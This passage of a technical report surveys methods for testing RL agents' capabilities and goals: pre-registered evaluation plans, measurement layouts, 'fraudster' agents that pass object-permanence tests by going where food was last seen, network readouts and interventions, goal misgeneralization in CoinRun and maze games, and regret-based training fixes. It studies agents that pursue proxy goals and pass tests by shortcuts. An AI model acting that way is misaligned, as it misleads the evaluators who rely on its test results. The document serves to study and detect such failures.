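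Stopping when the result looks good also raises the risk that a guesser passes. If the experimenter checks after 10, 20 and 30 states and stops as soon as the probability of scoring at least that well by guessing falls below 0.05, a guesser will pass 6.9% of the time. More frequent checks would raise that rate further.

Researchers can also select among seeds. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known five-run result for an algorithm called SAC. Their 30 runs had a lower average and varied more. Adding a period of random exploration, which the original code included but the paper did not mention, brought the average close to the published one. The best five of the 30 seeds matched the published result even more closely. A reader cannot tell from the published graph whether the original researchers picked their seeds, because five ordinary runs can also look unusually consistent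 by luck.

Patterson and colleagues also warn against discarding runs in which training fails, or rerunning them with a new seed. The equivalent in a behavioural probe would be dropping an agent because it stood still in the test.

The main remedy is to choose the states, scoring rule, number of trials and stopping point before running the test, and then report the results for every state and seed. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act or hold back, the researchers set their criteria and thresholds before looking at the corresponding results. They also note that dividing the same task families in new ways doesn't produce independent samples of new families.

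Official guidance has begun to cover some of this. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring, consider whether they have enough test items, and document every change to the procedure and its effect on the results. It formally excludes evaluations of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what many behavioural probes measure. The draft that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks.

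An experimenter with a fixed plan can still follow up a surprise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* discloses that one of its analyses was devised after the runs were scored, so readers can treat it as a suggestion that needs a new test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came up with their colour explanation after seeing the first results, then trained new agents on black backgrounds to check it.

An experimenter can divide the test states into two sets, using the first to find bugs, adjust the scoring rule and look for unexpected behaviour. The second set is held out for one final test, with the rule fixed. If the experimenter changes the rule after seeing the held-out results, the next test needs new states, which a simulator can usually generate easily.

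## From scores to a claim about capability

Finding hidden food requires sight, memory, navigation and object permanence, so an agent's chance of success is roughly the product of its chances of managing each one. An agent that finds the food in 40% of tests could be almost perfect at three of these and manage the fourth 40% of the time, or it could manage each about 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

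A control with a transparent wall narrows down the possible explanations for an agent's score, but it removes the need for memory as well as for object permanence. To separate the two, the experimenter needs a task that requires memory but has no hidden object. For example, a light could flash on the left or right, and food could appear on that side ten seconds later, after the agent has had to choose.

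| Task | Needs memory | Needs object permanence | Agent E correct | Agent F correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food behind a transparent wall | No | No | 92% | 92% |
| A light flashes, and food appears there later | Yes | No | 90% | 51% |
| Food behind an opaque wall | Yes | Yes | 52% | 50% |

Both agents guess when the food is hidden. Agent E can see, steer and remember, so its failure suggests that it lacks object permanence. Agent F can't remember which side the light was on, which is enough to explain its failure, so its results are almost no evidence of whether it has object permanence.

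Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference "triangulation". It is easy to do by eye with three tasks, but it requires a statistical model when there are thousands of tasks that differ in distance, food size, ramps, lava and time out of sight.

### How a measurement layout works

Their model is a *measurement layout*, a network of equations that links each task's demands to one agent's abilities. An experimenter builds and uses it in five steps.

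1. Describe every task by its features. Some are demands, such as the distance to the food. Others should not matter but might, such as whether the food is on the left or right.
2. List the ways in which agents may differ. *Capabilities* are what the agent can do, *biases* are preferences that affect its results, and *noise* covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Together, the agent's values for these make up its *cognitive profile*.
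3. Write a *linking function* for each connection, which turns abilities and demands into a probability of success.
4. Begin with little or no assumption about the agent's abilities, then use its passes and failures to work out which profiles are probable. The result is a range of plausible values for each ability.
5. Put the profile and the features of a new task into the same equations to predict how the agent will do.

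Most of the linking functions use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If x is ability minus demand, the probability of success is 50% when the two are equal and approaches 100% as ability rises further above demand. Ability is therefore in the same units as demand, so an agent with a navigation ability of 3 has a 50% chance of managing a distance of 3.

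The experimenter also has to decide how abilities combine. If the agent needs both abilities, as with sight and navigation, the layout multiplies the two probabilities. If one ability can make up for the other, the layout adds them.

Item response theory and other older methods from psychology also infer abilities from test scores, but they estimate each person's ability relative to a group, so the estimates can shift when new people join. A measurement layout needs only one agent's results, which suits a field where the population of agents keeps changing. But the agent has to attempt many different tasks, and someone who understands those tasks has to choose the features and equations.

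### Thursday and MadStorks

Burden and colleagues first tried a simple layout on 68 entries to the Animal-AI competition, using 69 tasks that mostly required the agent to see food and reach it. It has two capabilities, one bias and one noise term:

navigation = σ(N − d(1 + b/2) + r·x)

vision = σ(V − s)

P(success) = (1 − e) × navigation × vision + e × (1 − a)

N is the agent's navigation ability and d is the distance to the food. The term b increases the effective distance when the agent has to turn. It is 0 for food in front, 0.5 to the side and 1 behind. The agent's bias is r, positive if it favours the right, and x is −1 for food on the left, 0 for the centre and +1 for the right. V is visual ability, and s is the size of the food on a reversed scale, so small food has a high value. The noise level is e, and a is the agent's average success rate.

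Two entrants, named Thursday and MadStorks, had almost the same average but different profiles. The table gives the mean estimates and their standard deviations.

| | Thursday | MadStorks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 28% |
| Navigation ability (0 to 5.3) | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 0.39 ± 0.33 |
| Visual ability (0 to 1.9) | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 0.32 ± 0.27 |
| Bias to the right | 1.14 ± 0.76 | 0.19 ± 0.79 |
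| Noise | 0.06 ± 0.06 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |

According to Burden and colleagues, Thursday navigates better but loses the advantage by going right when the food is on the left. To estimate the size of this effect from the equations, suppose the largest food is one unit away on the right. With the mean estimates, Thursday's navigation term is σ(0.71 − 1.25 + 1.14) = 65%. If the food is on the left, the bias changes sign and the term falls to 16%. With vision and noise included, Thursday's predicted success rate is about 40% on the right and 13% on the left, compared with about 24% and 20% for MadStorks.

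The estimates are too uncertain to establish this difference. Thursday's lead in navigation ability is 0.32, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.6. The layout began with a standard deviation of 1 for each bias, and 69 tasks reduced it only to about 0.8, so the results give little information about which side either agent prefers. The profile can still help in designing a better test. With 30 mirrored pairs of the task above, Thursday should show a gap of about 27 points between right and left, with a standard error of about 11.

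The equations also cap the vision term at σ(1.9), or 87%, even for the largest food, because visual ability cannot exceed 1.9. Several entrants succeeded in 99% of the tasks, so the layout must underestimate the best agents unless the researchers' program rescales the terms in a way their table of equations omits.

### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entrants, so the researchers could not check the inferred profiles against them. For object permanence, they ran a blind test. One team made up 30 agents, each of which consisted only of a rule, such as "pass 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with lava". The team used these rules to generate passes and failures on 2,188 tasks from the O-PIAAGETS battery, without running anything in an arena. A second team, which knew the battery but not the rules, tried to work out what each agent could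 do.

The second team's layout had seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, moving over flat ground, and dealing with ramps, lava and platforms. It also included a left-right bias and noise. The memory term was the logistic function of the difference between memory ability and the number of seconds the food was out of sight. For object permanence, the demand was that number of seconds multiplied by the number of other places where the food could be. The layout multiplied the resulting probability by the memory term, and set the whole object permanence term to 1 if nothing hid the food.

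This turns object permanence into a quantity. A score of 20 would mean an even chance of success, before allowing for memory, when the food is out of sight for four seconds and there are five other places to consider. The score is closer to a measure of how well an agent keeps track of hidden objects as the task gets harder than a test of whether it has the concept at all. This choice affected the results. One simulated agent had object permanence but got confused when there were many hiding places, and the layout gave it a lower object permanence score.

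Some of the agents and the second team's conclusions were as follows.

| Agent | Rule used to generate its results | Second team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has object permanence; passes 95% of tasks, but 10% of those with lava | Has object permanence; trouble with lava |
| 11 | Has object permanence; often misses small food | Has object permanence; poor vision |
| 8 | Has object permanence; passes 95% of tasks, but 10% of those with a very green wall | Has object permanence; slight trouble with lava |
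| 23 | Passes basic navigation and cup tasks, and fails the others | Weak object permanence; trouble with platforms |
| 15 | Goes to where the food was last visible | Has object permanence; no weakness |

The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did particularly well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, when the layout included that weakness. It missed agent 8's problem with green walls because the layout did not include wall colour.

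The researchers also compared the estimated abilities with the true ones, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. For object permanence, the root-mean-square error was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose rules used only features in the layout. Guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of about 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.5 if they were all 0 or 1. The 0.13 figure is a best case, since a real agent's behaviour may depend on features that nobody thought to include.

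Agent 23 shows that a layout can predict well for the wrong reason. The agent's rule depended on the type of task, which was not in the layout. Among the tests of object permanence, only the cup tests had no platforms, so "fails if there is a platform" fitted the results almost as well. Burden and colleagues scored predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent 23 passed about half its tasks, so always predicting its average pass rate gave a score of 0.25. The layout scored 0.012, which is nearly perfect. Its predictions would hold only while the cup tests were the only ones without platforms, so a cup test with a platform would reveal the mistake.

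### The fraudsters

Agents 15 and 16, which the researchers called "fraudsters", followed a policy of going where the food was last visible. Agent 15 passed every task where this policy works and failed the rest, while agent 16 passed 95% of those tasks and 25% of the others. The second team concluded that both agents had object permanence. The layout's estimate of that ability was as high for them as for an agent that passed every task, with an equally small standard deviation.

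Only some of the chick tests can expose this policy, and the selection had 36 chick tests, 359 cup tests and 191 grid tests. Agent 15 therefore passed 99% of its tasks, more than an agent with object permanence that made ordinary mistakes. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tests more weight when an agent does well on everything else.

The number of tests was not the main problem, however, because 20 would be plenty for a model that included the last-seen policy as a possibility. Suppose 20 of the chick tests separate object permanence from a last-seen policy, and an agent passes five of them. If an agent with object permanence would pass 95% of such tests and one with a last-seen policy would pass 25%, the result would be more than 100 trillion times as probable under the last-seen policy.

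None of the layout's features recorded whether the food was still where it had last been visible, so the layout could not group those 15 failures together. Among 2,188 results, a little noise or a slightly lower ability could explain them. Adding more chick tests to the same layout would have lowered the agent's score for some ability, but not necessarily the right one, because those tests also involve lava, darkness and a delay.

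A model can rule out a rival explanation only if some tasks distinguish that explanation from the concept and a feature of the model marks those tasks. The battery included such tasks, but the layout had no feature that marked them. The remedy is to add a yes-or-no feature for whether the last-seen policy would succeed, and a term for how strongly the agent follows that policy. An experimenter could do the same for each rival policy identified before the test.

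Burden and colleagues advise that if a layout's estimates remain very uncertain, the layout needs more tasks or is missing an ability or bias. Precise estimates can still be wrong, as they were for the fraudsters, because their precision depends on the assumption that one of the layout's explanations is correct.

### Reading a hidden object's position from the network

If an agent keeps track of food behind a wall, something in its network must change with the food's position. Looking for that change is a second way to check an explanation based on behaviour. Researchers usually do this with a simple classifier called a probe. This report uses *readout* for both the classifier and its result, to avoid confusion with behavioural probes.

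An experimenter runs the agent through many episodes, records the network's internal activity while the food is out of sight, and labels each record with the food's true position. The experimenter then uses part of the data to train a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted values, to predict the position from the activity, and tests it on scenes it has not seen. The classifier may rely on information that has nothing to do with what the agent learned, so experimenters commonly fit the same kind of classifier to the current image or to an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

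In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) did this with agents that had learned a version of hide-and-seek. In simulated rooms, one agent hid an object such as a cup or a tomato and another looked for it. After training, the researchers moved an object behind a row of books. At each step when the object was almost entirely out of sight, they used a classifier to try to read from the network which part of the image it would have occupied. The test used objects, rooms and tables that were not in the classifier's training data.

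The readout was correct 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The alternatives included an untrained network, an agent trained only to search, and a combination of the last four images, and the best of them reached 59.6%. The trained network therefore contained some extra information about the hidden object, but the best alternative achieved most of the improvement over guessing. The network also receives the agent's last action as input, so if the object moved in the agent's hand, as in a related experiment by the same researchers, the network could have tracked it partly from the agent's movement commands.

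Weihs and colleagues also tested whether the agent acted on what it had seen. When the searching agent was about to claim the object, they turned the agent once to the left or right and made the object vanish. The agent then took four more steps. For comparison, they replayed the same episode with the object invisible throughout. Agents that had seen the object were more likely to turn back towards where it had been, with a difference in log-odds of 0.08, give or take 0.02. If an agent that had never seen the object turned back half the time, one that had seen it would do so about 52% of the time.

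Weihs and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent can act on its understanding of object permanence. The effect is probably real but very small. It would also appear in an agent that simply returns to where it last saw something, as the fraudsters did.

### Reward and readout can disagree

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures reward and readout separately in much simpler tasks, where the best possible play is known. In one task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the rest are random. It earns a reward only if the finished sequence has an even number of 1s. The agent sees every symbol but has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This is the task's hidden *state*, and a readout can check whether the network contains it.

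Allchin trained agents on 153 new tasks of this type, with five random seeds for each. A readout counted as failed if it achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always naming the most common state. The same kind of network could learn the states when trained on the right answers, so its size and design did not cause the failures.

In 103 of the tasks, no symbol takes two different states to the same state. Counting 1s is an example, because every earlier symbol still matters. The readout failed in 86 of these tasks and in 20 of the other 50, where some symbols erase part of the history and recent ones may be enough. One possible reason is that a single random symbol late in a counting task can make an odd and an even count equally likely, so the final reward is weak evidence of whether an earlier choice was good.

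Most agents without a readable state also earned little reward. Of the 106 tasks where the readout failed, only two had an average reward of at least 85% of the best possible. The readout succeeded in the other 26 tasks that reached that level, so in this collection a high reward usually came with a readable state. That proportion depends on the mix of tasks, which is very different in a hidden-food battery where guessing the last place the food was visible works 99% of the time.

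Low reward was harder to interpret. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the agent earned 41% of the best possible reward even though the readout worked well. In a task based on the check digits of product barcodes, it also earned far less than it could have, and the readout was no better than guessing. Allchin calls the first problem a planning gap and the second a perception gap, and concludes that behaviour cannot distinguish them.

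That conclusion is too broad. The study's behavioural measures were total reward and how much it fell in longer episodes. A test state could be more informative. The experimenter could give the agent two sequences that end in the same few symbols, one with an odd number of 1s and the other with an even number, then let it choose the last symbol. If it reliably chooses 1 after the odd count and 0 after the even one, its network must contain the state. If it chooses the same symbol both times, either problem remains possible, and a readout would help.

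### Changing the activity to see whether the choice changes

A successful readout shows that the network contains information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose m is the list of values in the network's memory, and the network scores each possible action by multiplying m by a table of weights, W. Suppose moving the hidden food from left to right changes m only by adding a fixed list u. A classifier can then read the food's side perfectly. But if W × u = 0, the move doesn't change any action's score, so the agent chooses as it would if the food were on the other side. A network can contain information that the agent doesn't use because the information is a by-product of processing images, or because it is correlated with something else the agent needs.

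The experimenter can test whether the agent uses the information by changing it. For hidden food, the experimenter would wait until the food is behind the left-hand wall, alter the activity so that the readout is "right", and see whether the agent goes right. An equally large change in a random direction is a necessary control, since any disturbance might alter the choice.

Allchin made such changes in agents with a planning gap, on a task where the sequence had to end in 101. Across five agents, each trained with a different seed, the choice changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes of the same size. Three agents were above the random level, so they used the information at least some of the time. The other two were not, although the state was readable in this task.

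Even the negative results leave some doubt. A network may store the same information in several places, so changing it in one place may not change the agent's choice. A linear classifier may also fail to read out information stored in a more complicated form. Allchin checked this with a more flexible classifier, and 103 of the 106 failures remained.

The clearest example of a successful change concerns planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Earlier work had found that the agent solved more puzzles when given extra time before moving. This behaviour suggests planning, but other processes could also produce it.

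The researchers first fitted readouts to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These readouts did far better than readouts from the image of the board. The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps. The predictions became more accurate while it waited, as expected if the network was improving a plan.

Finally, they built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never go here" to the short route's squares and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. They tried this separately in each of the network's three layers.

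| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to keep the agent off it. Their results also varied widely, so five random patterns give only a rough baseline. But the chosen patterns did much better in almost every case and changed a whole route, not just the next move. So Bush and colleagues have good evidence that this agent uses the information they read out.

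The player can see the whole board in Sokoban, so these results do not show that a network tracks hidden objects. The same method could test for that, but the experimenter would have to choose the test states just as carefully. In an ordinary cup test, the food is still where the agent last saw it, so a readout fitted to those trials would work just as well on a fraudster, and changing the activity would send the fraudster to the other cup. To distinguish a fraudster from an agent that tracks the food, the experimenter has to apply the readout after a blackout in which the food has rolled on, and see whether it gives the food's position when the lights went out or its current position.

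## Testing which goal the agent pursues and which situations it can handle

An agent may find food reliably without being guided by the food. If the food was always against the left-hand fence in training, the agent may be heading for the fence instead. An experimenter can check by putting the food somewhere else and watching where the agent goes. This test state separates two things that always occurred together in training, so the agent's choice shows which one guides it.

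The choice is informative only if the agent still has the skill to reach either one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes two ways of failing in a new situation. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible and may get stuck or walk into an enemy. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

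### Moving the coin

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen collection of arcade games, which generate new levels automatically. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

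For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with other seeds behaved the same way.

The agent did collect some coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of these experiments, notes that the agent sometimes ran into one by accident. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have attracted it a little. But *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, reports a 3.63% advantage for its own ordinary agent and suggests that skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck could explain it, since an agent that survives longer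 passes more coins.

Training reward could not have revealed the agent's preference. In every training level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right can take the same path and earn the same 10 points. The share of episodes in which the difference matters, f in the earlier formula for average reward, is therefore zero, so the two agents' average rewards are equal however many episodes the experimenter runs.

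Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in only 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's account estimated from the graph that misgeneralization fell to about a third, and noticed that agents got stuck or died more often.

Even then, the problem would barely lower the average training reward. Suppose the coin moves in 2% of levels, and an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in half of those levels and in all the others. The agent's average reward is then 9.9 instead of 10.

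*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by other researchers, repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position differently. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level then found coins anywhere in the level, so training did not have to include every position in the test.

### The wall at the end of the level

The original agent might have been running right or heading for the wall, since the coin had always been beside a wall. To distinguish these explanations, Langosco and colleagues used an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

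This is evidence against the wall being the agent's goal, but it isn't decisive. In training, the episode ended when the agent took the coin, so the agent never had to learn to stop at the wall. An agent that was seeking the wall might keep going out of habit. Starting the agent in the middle of a level with the wall on its left would be a better test, provided the agent could move left as easily as right.

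The experiment also showed that the network's estimate of future reward can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. The agents had learned with PPO, which trains a *critic* alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come. The agent does not use this estimate when choosing an action. The estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and in 950 images from different parts of the levels, a visible coin made no significant difference to it. An experimenter who looked only at the critic's estimates would conclude that the agent was seeking the wall, and would wrongly expect it to stop there.

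### Cheese, colours and keys

In another Procgen game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Again, pursuing either goal had earned the same reward in training, because the path to the cheese was also the path to the corner in every maze.

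The researchers next trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. In CoinRun, small changes to the coin's position had been enough, so the amount of variation needed in training differs between games.

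Langosco and colleagues also ran the original yellow-line experiment, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek later followed up with over 1,000 agents. The original agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked its way to the gem.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests.

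Suppose a training level has five keys and ten chests. An agent has to collect all five keys to earn the most reward. In a test level with ten keys and five chests, the last five keys are useless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

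The agent's reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but the total does not show why, since an agent that got lost could score just as low. The order in which the agent visits keys and chests is more informative.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. The commenter on the earlier account suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. An experimenter could test between these descriptions by placing the agent beside a chest with one key in hand and the other keys far away. If the commenter is right, the agent should leave the chest and collect the other keys first.

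### Calculating whether a path has a goal

To distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill more formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes, written τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R, with occasional random moves. The other is that it is a "device", which follows a simple rule d that picks a direction from what is in the next square. Each explanation covers many possible goals or rules, so the calculation averages over them:

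p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R), summed over the goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d), summed over the rules

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the goal explanation is, on average, the more probable one for its paths. The researchers tested this criterion on paths they generated with hand-written rules in a 20-by-20 grid. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation makes the path more probable.

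| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that the path has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation correctly classifies the path in the second row as goal-directed, although the path leads to the wrong place. The two logarithms differ by 15.9, so such a path is about 8 million times as probable if the agent has a goal as it is if the agent has none.

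However, the result depends on which goals and rules the researchers include. These devices respond only to the square in front of them, so they are a weak alternative to explaining the agent's behavior by a goal. In CoinRun, "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" is a fairly simple rule, and a larger set of devices might explain the agent's path just as well as a goal does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful set of possible goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

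### Choices at a junction

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely at one of the maze agents that Langosco's group had trained. During this agent's training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. The mazes have no loops, so each square can be reached by only one direct route. If the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate, they do so at a single junction, which the researchers call a *decision square*.

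The agent was run in 10,000 random mazes, and those without a decision square or with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region were then discarded. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. Its behaviour therefore didn't fit a single goal, whether reaching the cheese or reaching the corner.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was further from the corner in a straight line, or further from the junction, either in a straight line or along the path. A statistical model using these three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes.

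| Distances in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None; always predict that the agent reaches the cheese | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except junction to cheese along the path | 81.9% |
| All except junction to cheese in a straight line | 81.7% |

Path length and straight-line distance from the junction usually rise and fall together, which may be why leaving out either one makes so little difference. The evidence for path length is stronger, because the researchers also showed an example where the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer but the straight-line distances were the same. They are more cautious about straight-line distance from the junction.

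As with the cups, success also depends on navigation, and a longer path gives the agent more chances to take a wrong turn. Scoring the first move after the junction would avoid this problem.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts. An experimenter who tested it only with cheese near the corner might report that it seeks cheese, while one who used only distant cheese might report that it seeks the corner. Any claim about the agent's goal therefore has to include the range of test states.

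Agents trained with the cheese in only the corner square or a 2 by 2 region did not pursue it outside the 5 by 5 region. Agents trained with larger regions, from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, were less likely to reach the cheese when it was further from the corner.

The researchers also found 11 sets of values in the network that seemed to record where the cheese was. They replaced these values with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most probable move at the junction changed. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The network therefore uses information about the cheese, even though the agent sometimes goes elsewhere.

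A later study gave an agent more than two things to choose from. It used Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco's group had adapted for Keys and Chests. The player collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a lock with each, then reaches a gem. After training a network on Heist, the researchers removed the locks and put the three keys and the gem in different arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could now go straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first about 93% of the time.

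In the training levels with all three locks, taking the blue key first was the only way to get the gem, so reward could not show whether the agent would skip an unnecessary key. Adding the same number to every value in one layer of the network could make the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting a number made it go to the red key first in at most 52% of trials. Such large changes can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal play, so they are better evidence that the agent's preference can be changed than of how it normally chooses.

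### Has the agent got anything wrong?

One could object that the CoinRun agent made no mistake. Its designers wanted it to seek the coin, but in training it never earned more for doing that than for running to the right-hand end, so its rewards gave no indication of which goal they meant.

Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They write that misgeneralization is unavoidable in such cases if the network and learning algorithm happen to favour a goal other than the one the designers intended. They also say choosing the yellow gem over the red line is an error only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

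The objection is a good reason to blame the training levels instead of the agent, but the test is just as useful. Someone who plans to use the agent where coins may be anywhere needs to know that it will probably run past them. Here, "goal" can simply mean a short description of the choices to expect from the agent.

The objection also does not apply to agents that earned more for pursuing the designers' goal in some training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls the designers' goal the *true goal* and the alternative the *proxy goal*. A level *distinguishes* the goals if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still earn less than it could by pursuing the true goal. In all other levels, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly also earns as much as it could by pursuing the true goal.

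Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and suppose the reward in each level runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal has an average reward at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This is the same kind of limit as the earlier f(1 − c) limit on how much a rarely needed concept can add to an agent's average reward.

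The researchers tested this in three simplified games: one where the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training on random levels, agents continued to misgeneralize until the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy reached about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game. Below those shares, agents still followed the proxy in the test, even though they had earned more for pursuing the true goal in some training levels.

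### Training on the levels that distinguish the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding these rare levels and training on them more often. For each level, they calculate the agent's *regret*, which is the best possible average reward minus the agent's average reward. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. A second program, the *adversary*, picks levels with high regret, so the mouse sees more of these mazes until it learns to go to the cheese.

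In theory, this solves the problem for any levels the adversary can choose. The aim is to minimize the agent's highest regret. The researchers prove that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward on any mix of those levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof requires the agent to observe the whole level, but the researchers also give a modified version for agents that cannot.

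In practice, the regret-based methods were more reliable than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. In the corner game, all of them produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some worked with even fewer. The most successful method made small edits to high-regret levels and was given the highest possible reward in each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

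A training program normally has to estimate the highest possible reward, for example from the best result so far. In Keys and Chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so this estimate can be too low. The estimated regret is then low, so the adversary passes over the levels the agent needs to train on. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in that game.

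The researchers also tested how far the learned behaviour extended by placing the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Agents trained with better methods, or with more levels that distinguished the goals, succeeded in more of these positions. Testing every position can reveal a remaining preference for the corner.

With these methods, an experimenter does not need to think of every proxy goal in advance. But some levels must separate the goals, and the reward must be correct in those levels. If the cheese is always yellow, no choice of levels will show whether the agent seeks cheese or anything yellow, so someone still has to build a test state with cheese of another colour.

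If none of the available levels separates the goals, a method that only replays them cannot help. The editing method worked even then, but only when its edits could create levels that separated the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work on agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with some penalty for asking. In *CoinRun*, an agent using a method called ACE kept learning in the test levels without reward information, and the study reports that it correctly pursued the coin.

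### Kitchen tests for agents with partners

An agent can have the right goal and still be unable to handle a rare situation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) tested for this in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both players get 20 points for each soup served.

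The researchers borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs and the output each should produce. They listed unusual situations and turned each into a test with a time limit, keeping only those where a person could easily see what the agent should do. They also watched trained agents and played with them to find more cases.

| Type of test | Example | What the agent must do |
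|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Unusual partner | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Unusual partner, with memory | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

Small details, such as where an object lies, can change what a trained agent does, so the researchers wrote several versions of each test and used 50 runs to measure how often an agent passed. They compared these scores with the average reward each agent got when paired with 20 simulated partners.

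The two measures differ most clearly for two kinds of simulated cook that also served as training partners. One had learned to imitate recorded human games. The other was a hand-written planner that chose tasks from a list and had some human-like flaws.

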